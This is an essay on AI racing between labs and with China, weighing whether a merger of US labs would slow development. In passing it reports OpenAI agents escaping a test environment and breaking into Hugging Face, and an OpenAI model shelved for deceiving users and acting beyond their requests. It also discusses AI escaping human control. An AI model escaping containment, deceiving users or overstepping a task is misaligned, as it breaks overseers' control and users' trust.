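| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
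| One competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor goes ahead with weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

In the first promise, Anthropic commits in writing to the pause that Aschenbrenner hoped a long lead would allow. But Anthropic does not limit "competitor" to American companies, so a Chinese developer close behind would also release it from the promise. And a government that took over the lab might not keep the policy.

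These clauses are the strongest evidence of racing between firms, because both companies changed their promises and named competitors as a reason. But both were anticipating what a rival might do. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers continued, "has not yet arisen."

Anthropic has also loosened rules for reasons it did not connect to competition. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum time between full safety assessments from three months to six, saying that frequent deadlines had left teams less time for thorough testing. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that such insiders mattered little to the threats the standard covered. Both explanations would also suit a company in a hurry, but neither is evidence that Anthropic was responding to a rival.

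There is less evidence about safety tests. In 2025, The Decoder, a technology news site, noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. At about the same time, OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Either racing or better testing tools could explain shorter reviews. An internal schedule showing that OpenAI moved a test to beat a competitor's launch would point to racing.

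### Delays in spite of competition

The best-documented schedule changes of 2026 were delays, and their immediate causes were government action and safety problems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The US government could evidently slow two competing labs without owning or merging them.

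OpenAI also slowed itself down. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. On August 18 OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Its new monitoring also needed about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

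On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, on September 3. GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed that month, a pace Gangwar called "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

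Then, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar reported that people had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

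This is the best case against the claim that rivalry always overrides safety. A company that cared only about staying ahead would have been tempted to release the model and fix it later. But racing can reduce caution without eliminating it. In the AI race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, teams often choose some safety, though less than they would without rivals.

OpenAI also gave up less with this decision than it seems, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and still had a new model to sell. And a model that deceives its users is a bad product, which a company might cancel for purely commercial reasons. A tougher test would be whether a lab shelves a model just after a competitor has overtaken it.

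### How close the American labs are

A delay hurts a lab more when a competitor is close behind. One independent comparison of the labs' models comes from the US government, which restricted GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 after deciding that its capabilities were similar to those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models. According to Nolan, the government had been restricting frontier models for only about two months by then, so the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on those capabilities was probably a matter of weeks.

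The gap between the two companies is small enough that either could lose its position by pausing for a few months. Merging them would also add little to the American lead over foreign developers unless the combined lab worked faster.

Comparisons of released models can misjudge the gap between labs, because labs keep their strongest systems to themselves for a time. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI revealed five days after GPT-6 Astra came out that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. Executives who know only their competitors' public models have to guess how advanced the unreleased ones are, and if they are worried, they will probably overestimate.

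### Statements from inside the labs

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay dated September 6, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier." He immediately added that he was not endorsing a great acceleration of AI research as the right choice for the research community. To keep its position, then, OpenAI is pursuing a course that he would not necessarily recommend to the whole field. This admission gives OpenAI's critics an argument, so it deserves more weight than an ordinary complaint about competitors.

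Pachocki also judged that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems try to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer." He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and said OpenAI would slow down on its own when necessary. By late November he was proposing industry-wide limits on AI development, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

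His essay also gives a reason to go fast that a merger wouldn't remove. He thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against dangerous AI built or misused by others. A single American project would face the same threat from criminals and foreign governments, and could use it to justify the same pace.

Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing straight to self-improving superintelligence. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

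Coxon had seen both companies from the inside and gave up a job to make his point, so his account is hard to dismiss as corporate messaging. It is still one researcher's view of other people's motives. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic colleague whose estimate of the extinction risk Ackerman cites, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best." If both accounts are right, well-meaning people may be under strong pressure, or they may have misjudged how much they could slow down.

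The broadest testimony is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, published on July 28. It says that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that might follow once AI automates AI research. An early copy had 1,171 signatories, and Nolan counted more than 1,200 the next day. The signatories included Pachocki; Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and senior staff at Google.

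The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a merger or an immediate pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party.

The signatories' wording gives only limited support to the claim that most of the pressure is between American firms. It mentions companies and countries together without ranking them. Their request for an international effort suggests that they also expected pressure from abroad, since a domestic rule would have been enough if domestic rivals were the whole problem. Their personal comments also vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally," while his colleague Micah Carroll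 worried about "international competitive pressures."

The 1,200 people who agree may be overestimating the pressure. But if the labs are in a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe between states, belief in that pressure can be enough to keep them racing.

### Where the commercial pressure comes from

Labs compete for customers, investors, staff and computing power, and a merger would affect each differently. The table assumes a full merger of the leading American labs under one director.

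| Source of pressure | Why it makes a lab hurry now | What would happen after a merger |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | They can switch to another lab's better model | They could no longer switch between the merged labs, but could still choose an outsider |
| Investors | They may put their money into whichever lab seems to be winning | They would stop choosing between the labs, but managers would compete for a public budget, and private owners of a joint venture would still want a return |
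| Staff | Researchers can move to a lab with better pay, more chips or faster progress | The labs would stop bidding against each other, but researchers would still compete for promotion, credit and control of the biggest training runs |
| Computing contracts | A lab that has promised to pay for data centers loses money while they sit idle | The bills would still be due, and teams would compete for time on the machines |

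A merger would reduce the pressure from competition for customers the most and the pressure from computing contracts the least, because those contracts create pressure even for a company with no rivals. A lab that has committed billions of dollars to chips needs revenue to pay for them, and new models bring in revenue. The government could take over the debts or renegotiate the contracts, but merging the labs would not by itself reduce the bills.

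Investor pressure extends well beyond the labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. Officials running a merged project would know that a long pause could hurt millions of voters' savings, which might make them as reluctant to stop as any chief executive.

A company can escape some of this pressure on its own. In September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. His explanation implies that public shareholders would have made the work harder. But the delay did not remove pressure from OpenAI's existing investors, and a company might also put off a share sale for financial reasons it prefers not to discuss.

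### Do insiders gain by blaming competitors?

Executives have good reasons to exaggerate the pressure from rivals. Claiming to be under pressure excuses them for continuing work they call dangerous and makes slowing down the government's responsibility. It also makes their technology sound powerful, which may attract investors. On September 12, Amodei called for the industry to pace itself, and the heads of rival labs agreed within hours. Mok accepted that their concern was probably real but warned that they also had large competitive, financial and political interests at stake. Even the July statement was not entirely independent of management, since Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

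Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, points to a gap between what technology companies say and what they pay lobbyists to do. According to Axios, he cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A lab that is rushing only because of its competitors should welcome a rule that slows them all equally. If it opposes such a rule, it may have its own reasons to move fast, and merging with its competitors would then slow it less than its executives' statements suggest.

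Less damning explanations for the lobbying are possible. OpenAI might object to the details of a particular bill, or to following different rules in different states. It might also fear that a state law would bind American labs but not Chinese ones. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared safety standards but also praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. They want to keep the rivalry but put common limits on it, a position that also suits a company near the front.

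The objection applies strongly to the July statement, which required almost nothing of the companies, and to Anthropic's account of why it dropped its pledge, since competition is a more respectable reason than money for breaking an expensive promise. It applies less to Coxon, who had already resigned, and to Pachocki, who described his own company's research priorities in terms its critics could use against it. Internal messages and launch schedules would be more convincing, because employees usually write them to get a model released rather than to persuade a regulator.

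## Whether the contest with China drives the pace

When AI workers described the pressure on their employers in July 2026, they mentioned both rival companies and rival countries. American officials talk mostly about China. If officials' fear of China would keep the labs moving fast even without competition at home, a merger would leave much of the pressure to race in place.

### The claim that China sets the pace

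American politicians of both parties say openly that they are racing China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples and criticizes them. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan begins by placing the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans enslaved to Chinese-mediated AI. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without European-style regulation. On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

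Politicians who dislike regulation have a reason to mention China whatever they believe about it, so most of these statements are weak evidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement is stronger evidence because he named a risk he would accept. When he ordered the military to adopt AI widely, he said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." An official who thinks that way would probably run a merged project at full speed.

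Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, gives the fullest version of the claim from inside a lab. Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs drew level with American ones, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and computer chips. It also doubts that a Chinese lab in the lead would be careful, since only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. Anthropic wants Washington to tighten chip export controls and stop Chinese labs from copying American models. It thinks these measures could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also make it easier to engage China on safety.

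Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, and its paper is mostly a forecast. It gives no example of an American lab cutting a test short because a Chinese model was about to come out. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied the same reasoning to his own proposal for slowing down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, which would limit even a lab leader who wants more caution.

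### The reply that China is following

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing to AGI. Most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its leaders had not made it a national target. Their main program, the AI+ Initiative, was meant to spread existing AI through the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and concluded that the race was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby for power plants, access to copyrighted data and lighter regulation.

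Part of this account is now out of date, because Chinese companies, at least, are more ambitious than they seemed in 2025. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the heads of Chinese labs now discuss recursive self-improvement in public. Zhipu is aiming for a "fully self-training" model next, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the concept "a very plain idea." The blogger has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

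There is less evidence that the Chinese state is racing. In November 2026 Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can legally buy, because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected the race to end within two years would probably buy every chip on offer. Chinese companies seem to want computing power now, while Beijing is willing to wait until China can make its own chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge."

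Arbel and Tokson make a separate objection, which would apply even if China were moving as fast as it could. They argue that the AI race has no finish line because discoveries spread to competitors. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson accept that a few technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, have stayed in few hands for decades, but these depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. Recursive self-improvement might also give the leader in AI a lasting advantage, but they doubt it because they expect diminishing returns, and expect hardware and electricity to eventually limit progress.

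If a leader's discoveries spread to its rivals within months, winning is worth less, which weakens the case for racing. But the leader also has to keep making new discoveries to stay ahead. An American government could therefore become less interested in a final victory without becoming more willing to stop.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

The best Chinese models are a few months behind, though the gap varies by skill. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Kimi is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

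The gap in computing power is much larger. According to an analysis of company product plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chinese labs can use more computing power than China produces. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which export law did not cover because the chips never enter China. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to limit that kind of access.

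A three-month lag seems hard to reconcile with such a large gap in chips. Part of the explanation is that test scores, copying and the ability to lead are different things.

**Benchmark lag** is the time since a leading model first reached the follower's current score. It covers only models that outsiders can test, so unreleased American systems may make the real gap longer. But Anthropic notes that Chinese labs also seem to be withholding their best models, which would make the gap shorter.

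**Copying speed** is how quickly a follower can reproduce what the leader has shown to work. OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Followers can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese labs had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

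**Taking the lead** requires finding out what works when nobody has shown the way. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs can keep up with less effort by following others closely, but lack the computing power to pass them, because discovering better methods takes many experiments.

Chinese labs can already lead on individual tests. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI's development and governance by the commentator 周力 (Zhou Li, 2026), reports that after its release in July, the original Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 189 models overall and first in a test of building web pages. That shows skill, but leading one test for a few weeks is much easier than staying ahead in general capability without an American model to follow.

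### Who would gain from a month's delay

Suppose one leading American lab delays its next model while everyone else continues at the same speed. The table uses an assumed lag of two weeks for that lab's closest American rival, which fits the evidence that the top labs are probably only weeks apart. For China's lag, it uses the estimates by Raschka and Epoch AI.

| Length of delay | Closest American rival | Best Chinese model, general tests | Best Chinese model, cybersecurity |
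|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 weeks ahead | 2 months behind | 5 to 6 months behind |
| 3 months | 2½ months ahead | Level | 3 to 4 months behind |
| 6 months | 5½ months ahead | 3 months ahead, if it can lead | Level or 1 month behind |

If an American lab slowed down, another American lab would be the first to gain. Domestic rivals are the more immediate reason to hurry in the decisions that labs make every week, such as whether to spend another month on testing. Chinese labs matter more for a pause of several months.

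Some customers may choose a Chinese model for its price, even if it is months behind. Zhou's estimates of the cost of using Chinese models range from a fraction to less than a tenth of the cost of comparable American ones. Most of these customers would choose the Chinese model whether or not an American lab took an extra month. By delaying, the lab would risk losing customers who want the best model available, and they would go to another American lab.

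If all the leading American labs merged, their closest rival would be Chinese, unless another capable company stayed outside. The merged project could delay for about three months before a Chinese model caught up on general tests, compared with about two weeks for a single lab today. This benefit would not require any new invention or change in Beijing's behavior.

The project's leaders would still have to decide which estimate of the American lead to believe. An official who wanted to keep going at full speed could cite the three-month figure, while a safety researcher could answer that China was six months behind in hacking, one of the most dangerous skills. A delay longer than the lead would also need a new justification, since Congress can slow American competitors but not Chinese ones.

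Merging the American labs would remove the competition among them, which is the stronger pressure, and would only make the existing pressure to compete with China more visible. The race would move to the international level only if the merger also led the Chinese government to try harder.

### How Beijing has reacted so far

China retaliated against American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for many advanced products (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Its main response to American export controls on chips has been to build its own. Anthropic points out, though, that China launched its largest semiconductor programs years before those controls. The controls may have made self-sufficiency more urgent, but China was already pursuing it.

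American models have also caused alarm in China. After Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. This fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that advances in AI would provoke China whatever Washington did with its labs, but one analyst's alarm does not show that China will start a national project.

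Evidence about the American government's own AI programs is thin. Zhou interprets recent events as Washington abandoning its hands-off policy and tightening national control over AI. He cites the proposal for leading labs to hand over about 5% of their shares, the $500 billion Stargate data center plan and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but does not list the Genesis Mission. Even a strong reaction to that program would be weak evidence about a merger, because the program leaves the labs free to compete. But if a Chinese commentator already sees a 5% shareholding as state control, Beijing is unlikely to regard a full merger as a routine business deal.

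China has not merged its own leading labs. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, are separate companies that release competing models. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. The government has also promised private businesses stronger legal protection. The Communist Party could reverse this quickly, since every Chinese lab is under its jurisdiction, but so far it has not even copied the American talk of a Manhattan Project.

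China's labs are still separate, which counts against the claim that China will centralize regardless of what the United States does. But the American labs are still separate too, so this does not show how China would respond to a merger. If Beijing merged its labs first, an American merger would look more like a response than a provocation. A Chinese merger that came only after an American one would be the best evidence yet that merging had moved the race to the international level.

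Arbel and Tokson think the two governments may be talking themselves into a security dilemma, in which each side's response to the other seems to prove that the race was real. Bauschard makes a related criticism of Amodei's plan for a safe lead. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Even if Americans see their lead as time for safety work, China could conclude that it has little time left to act.

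In November 2026, the United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump met Xi Jinping, and the two leaders still talked about AI safety. China can evidently tolerate some American pressure. But a state project that its own supporters describe as a way to win would be much more frightening than a chip rule that slows Chinese labs.

### A warning in the Party's journal

Chinese officials also have reasons to fear advanced AI itself. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？*, a commentary by 钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026) on who should take the blame if AI escapes control. Zhong blamed the American market-led approach for too little attention to safety and urged leading companies everywhere to add guardrails. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk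 of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried Anthropic's researchers.

*Qiushi* itself went further on November 16, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The warning appeared under the name Qing Yuan in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay said that during an "intelligence explosion," AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival, and that no single country could manage such risks alone. It also accused certain countries of using AI as a political tool, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming small clubs outside the United Nations. It blamed this behavior for declining trust between major powers, which makes it harder to assess risks together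 or control military AI.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It was probably deliberate, because the journal's website, 求是网, repeated it on November 27 in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). But some readers take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the essay does not call for slowing down.

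The essay matters for predicting how China would react to a merger, because a rival that fears a shared catastrophe has a reason to slow down that a rival who only wants to win does not have. Before November, it was unclear whether anyone with influence in Beijing took such a catastrophe seriously. Some evidently do, but a public essay cannot show whether they can influence spending.

### What the talks produced

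China's commerce ministry confirmed that the US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to hold another session by November. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz noted that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using it (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

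Before the talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five goals. The governments largely met two, an emergency channel and a date for further discussion. They did not publish a shared definition of a genuine security threat, agree to release all their research on controlling AI, or issue a joint presidential statement about slowing development.

The definition matters because China had asked for one. Shortly before the September talks, its state broadcaster, CCTV, set out two principles for discussing AI with the United States. It said that the governments should separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and that Washington should prove its rules bind American companies before asking China to accept them. CCTV suggested investigating companies such as Anthropic and submitting them to outside audits. Washington would find the second condition especially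 hard to meet if the merged project were secret.

Progress since then has been slow. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not announced a date for the next session. A week later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese outlet Caixin (财新网) on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the talks as set for November.

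Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they favored "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. He added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American labs needed to keep their lead.

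These agreements could stop an accident from turning into a war, which would make any race less dangerous, but they don't limit how fast either country develops AI. China may also not prefer a two-country deal on speed, because it wants the United Nations to remain the main forum, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

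### Could the United States slow down alone?

If Chinese labs mostly follow American ones, Washington may not need a deal. *America First*, a Substack essay written soon after the release of Kimi K3, makes this argument. American executives say China will overtake them if they slow down, but some of them also say Chinese labs advance by copying American ones. If the second claim is right, slowing American models would slow Chinese ones too.

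The essay is openly speculative, and its author accepts that Chinese teams are talented and have invented techniques that American labs now use. The argument depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. Suppose that China is three months behind, advances at the American pace while it has something to copy, and continues at a slower pace once it has caught up. These would be the results if all American development stopped for a year:

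| Share of Chinese progress that depends on copying | China's position after the year |
|---|---|
| None | 9 months ahead |
| Half | 4½ months ahead |
| 90% | About 1 month ahead |
| All | Level |

China catches up after three months in every case, so the United States could pause for about that long without losing its lead, whatever the share. After that, the share matters a great deal. Even at 90%, China would eventually take the lead, but slowly enough that Washington could see it happening and restart. *America First* suggests measuring how much of each foreign model derives from public American ones, which would be very useful because no one has a reliable figure.

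This simple calculation may overstate the danger to the United States, because Chinese labs have less computing power for their own experiments. It may also understate the danger, because a pause would free talented American researchers to work elsewhere and give China time to build more chips. The three-month starting point is only an estimate for general skills.

American labs could also keep developing models but delay their release, which would leave competitors less to copy. *America First* treats this as an advantage, since the labs would keep their lead. Delaying release would do less for safety, because some of the greatest dangers now arise before release. For example, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased at the time.

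In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, while Chinese open-weight models faced no such restrictions. This was a small test of slowing only American labs. In December, the best Chinese model was still about three months behind, so a short delay to releases need not end the US lead. Nobody tried stopping development for a year, and the test provides little evidence about what that would do.

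Slowing down first might also make a later agreement easier. It would partly meet China's demand that American rules apply to American companies, and China's fear of losing control gives it some reason to respond. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks that honestly showing China what American labs observe, and what the United States is doing about it, would be "a huge way to influence" it. If each country would rather match the other's restraint than race alone, as Katzke and Futerman believe, a visible American slowdown could give Beijing the confidence to follow.

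There is therefore a good case for the United States to pause alone for up to about three months, but the case for a longer pause is uncertain. A merger would make such a pause easier to order, but the government has already delayed releases by two separate labs. If the merged project were secret, China would find it harder to tell whether the Americans had slowed down.

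## Developers a merger would leave outside

A Chinese developer three months behind would limit how long a merged American project could pause. The limit would be tighter if the merger left out an American or allied developer that was less than three months behind. Which developers stayed outside would depend on whom the government invited and what the law let a president compel.

### Who the outsiders are and how far behind

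A frontier lab that refused to join would matter most. If Google stayed out, for example, the merged project could have a rival about two weeks behind, and it would give up nearly as much by pausing as a lab would today.

Other American developers are further back. On December 1, 2026, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, its first open-weight model of this kind. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Ergo 177 days behind the best closed models, nearly twice the lag of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Faisal's *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Amazon had assembled the team behind Ergo 11 months before the release. A company with enough money and chips can evidently get within six months of the frontier in under a year.

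Meta and Nvidia also release open-weight models, as does Mistral, a French company. Amazon compared several of them with the leading closed models:

| Test (higher is better) | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Meta's Muse Spark Open | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval-AA) | 86.2 | 86.7 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 74.2 | 59.1 | 56.6 | 75.2 |
| Machine learning (FrontierML) | 24.5 | 12.7 | 2.3 | 57.5 |
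| Very long tasks (Amazon's own test) | 20.5 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 72.6 |

The outside developers are close to the merging labs on everyday professional work but far behind on machine learning and very long tasks. A paused project could therefore lose customers to them long before any of them could automate AI research.

Estimates of the average gap also depend on the test. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026. An earlier LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure probably better reflects how far behind an outsider is.

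The gap may also be shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models take about 4.4 months to match the length of task that closed models can handle. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla also finds that the gap resets with each release cycle, so the forecast is weak.

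Startups are the hardest outsiders to assess, because nobody can measure how far a company is from the frontier until it releases something. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, set out to build superintelligence without selling products along the way.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Discussions of a compulsory merger usually turn to the Defense Production Act, the law that officials threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains the main powers in Title I of the Act:

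- The government can move its own orders to the front of a company's queue. Agencies do this regularly, including for software.
- The president can require a capable company to accept and carry out a defense contract.
- The president can allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them and on what conditions.

During the Korean War, the government used its allocation power to ration metals such as copper and aluminum between military and civilian producers. It has barely used the power since.

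The Act does not let a president seize a company. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A real president would probably have to act less directly than the fictional one in *AI 2027*, who uses the Act to shut down OpenBrain's competitors.

One way to stop outside developers from training frontier models would be to control computing power. The government could give the merged project a defense contract and order cloud companies to serve it first. If the project's orders filled every American data center large enough to train a frontier model, outsiders would have nowhere in the country to train one, even though they kept their staff and ideas. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes this as a possible "de-facto ban" on rival training runs, but adds that the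 plan's feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Rozenshtein's analysis suggests that courts are more likely to accept an order for something a company already sells than one for a new product. Cloud companies already rent out computing power, so an order to rent it to the project first would be fairly easy to defend. An order for a lab to hand over unreleased model designs would be much harder to defend. Federal rules let companies reject orders for items they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, and the Supreme Court has been skeptical of presidents who claim vast powers from vague laws.

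Amazon rents out computing power, but it also designs its own AI chips and uses its own data centers. To stop the next Ergo, officials would have to take capacity away from Amazon's researchers as well as its customers.

The Act would also give the project a weaker legal case for keeping computing power from outsiders during a pause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The project could plausibly claim that it needed every large data center while it was training at full speed. That claim would be harder to make once training stopped, unless the project's safety research used the same machines.

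These powers may also lapse soon. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the Act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The extension was part of a stopgap spending bill that became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. When the Act lapsed in 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority contracts until Congress renewed it. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a five-year renewal that would limit Title I to declared emergencies, disasters and public health crises. Under that bill, a president could still declare an emergency over AI, but would have to do so openly.

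Using the Act against AI labs could also weaken its support in Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that after the threat to Anthropic, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the law against American companies would destroy the bipartisan consensus behind it. The administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week, according to Lawfare, so no court tested it. Even so, companies that expect a long legal fight, with criminal penalties if they disobey, may agree to join before anyone orders them to.

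### London and Abu Dhabi

A merger might only partly absorb Google DeepMind, which has an American parent company but has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. The US government could press Google to transfer model weights, close projects or stop paying for training, but it could not order researchers in London to work for an American state project. British ministers could also object, since the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them block or set conditions on changes of control in sensitive industries, including AI.

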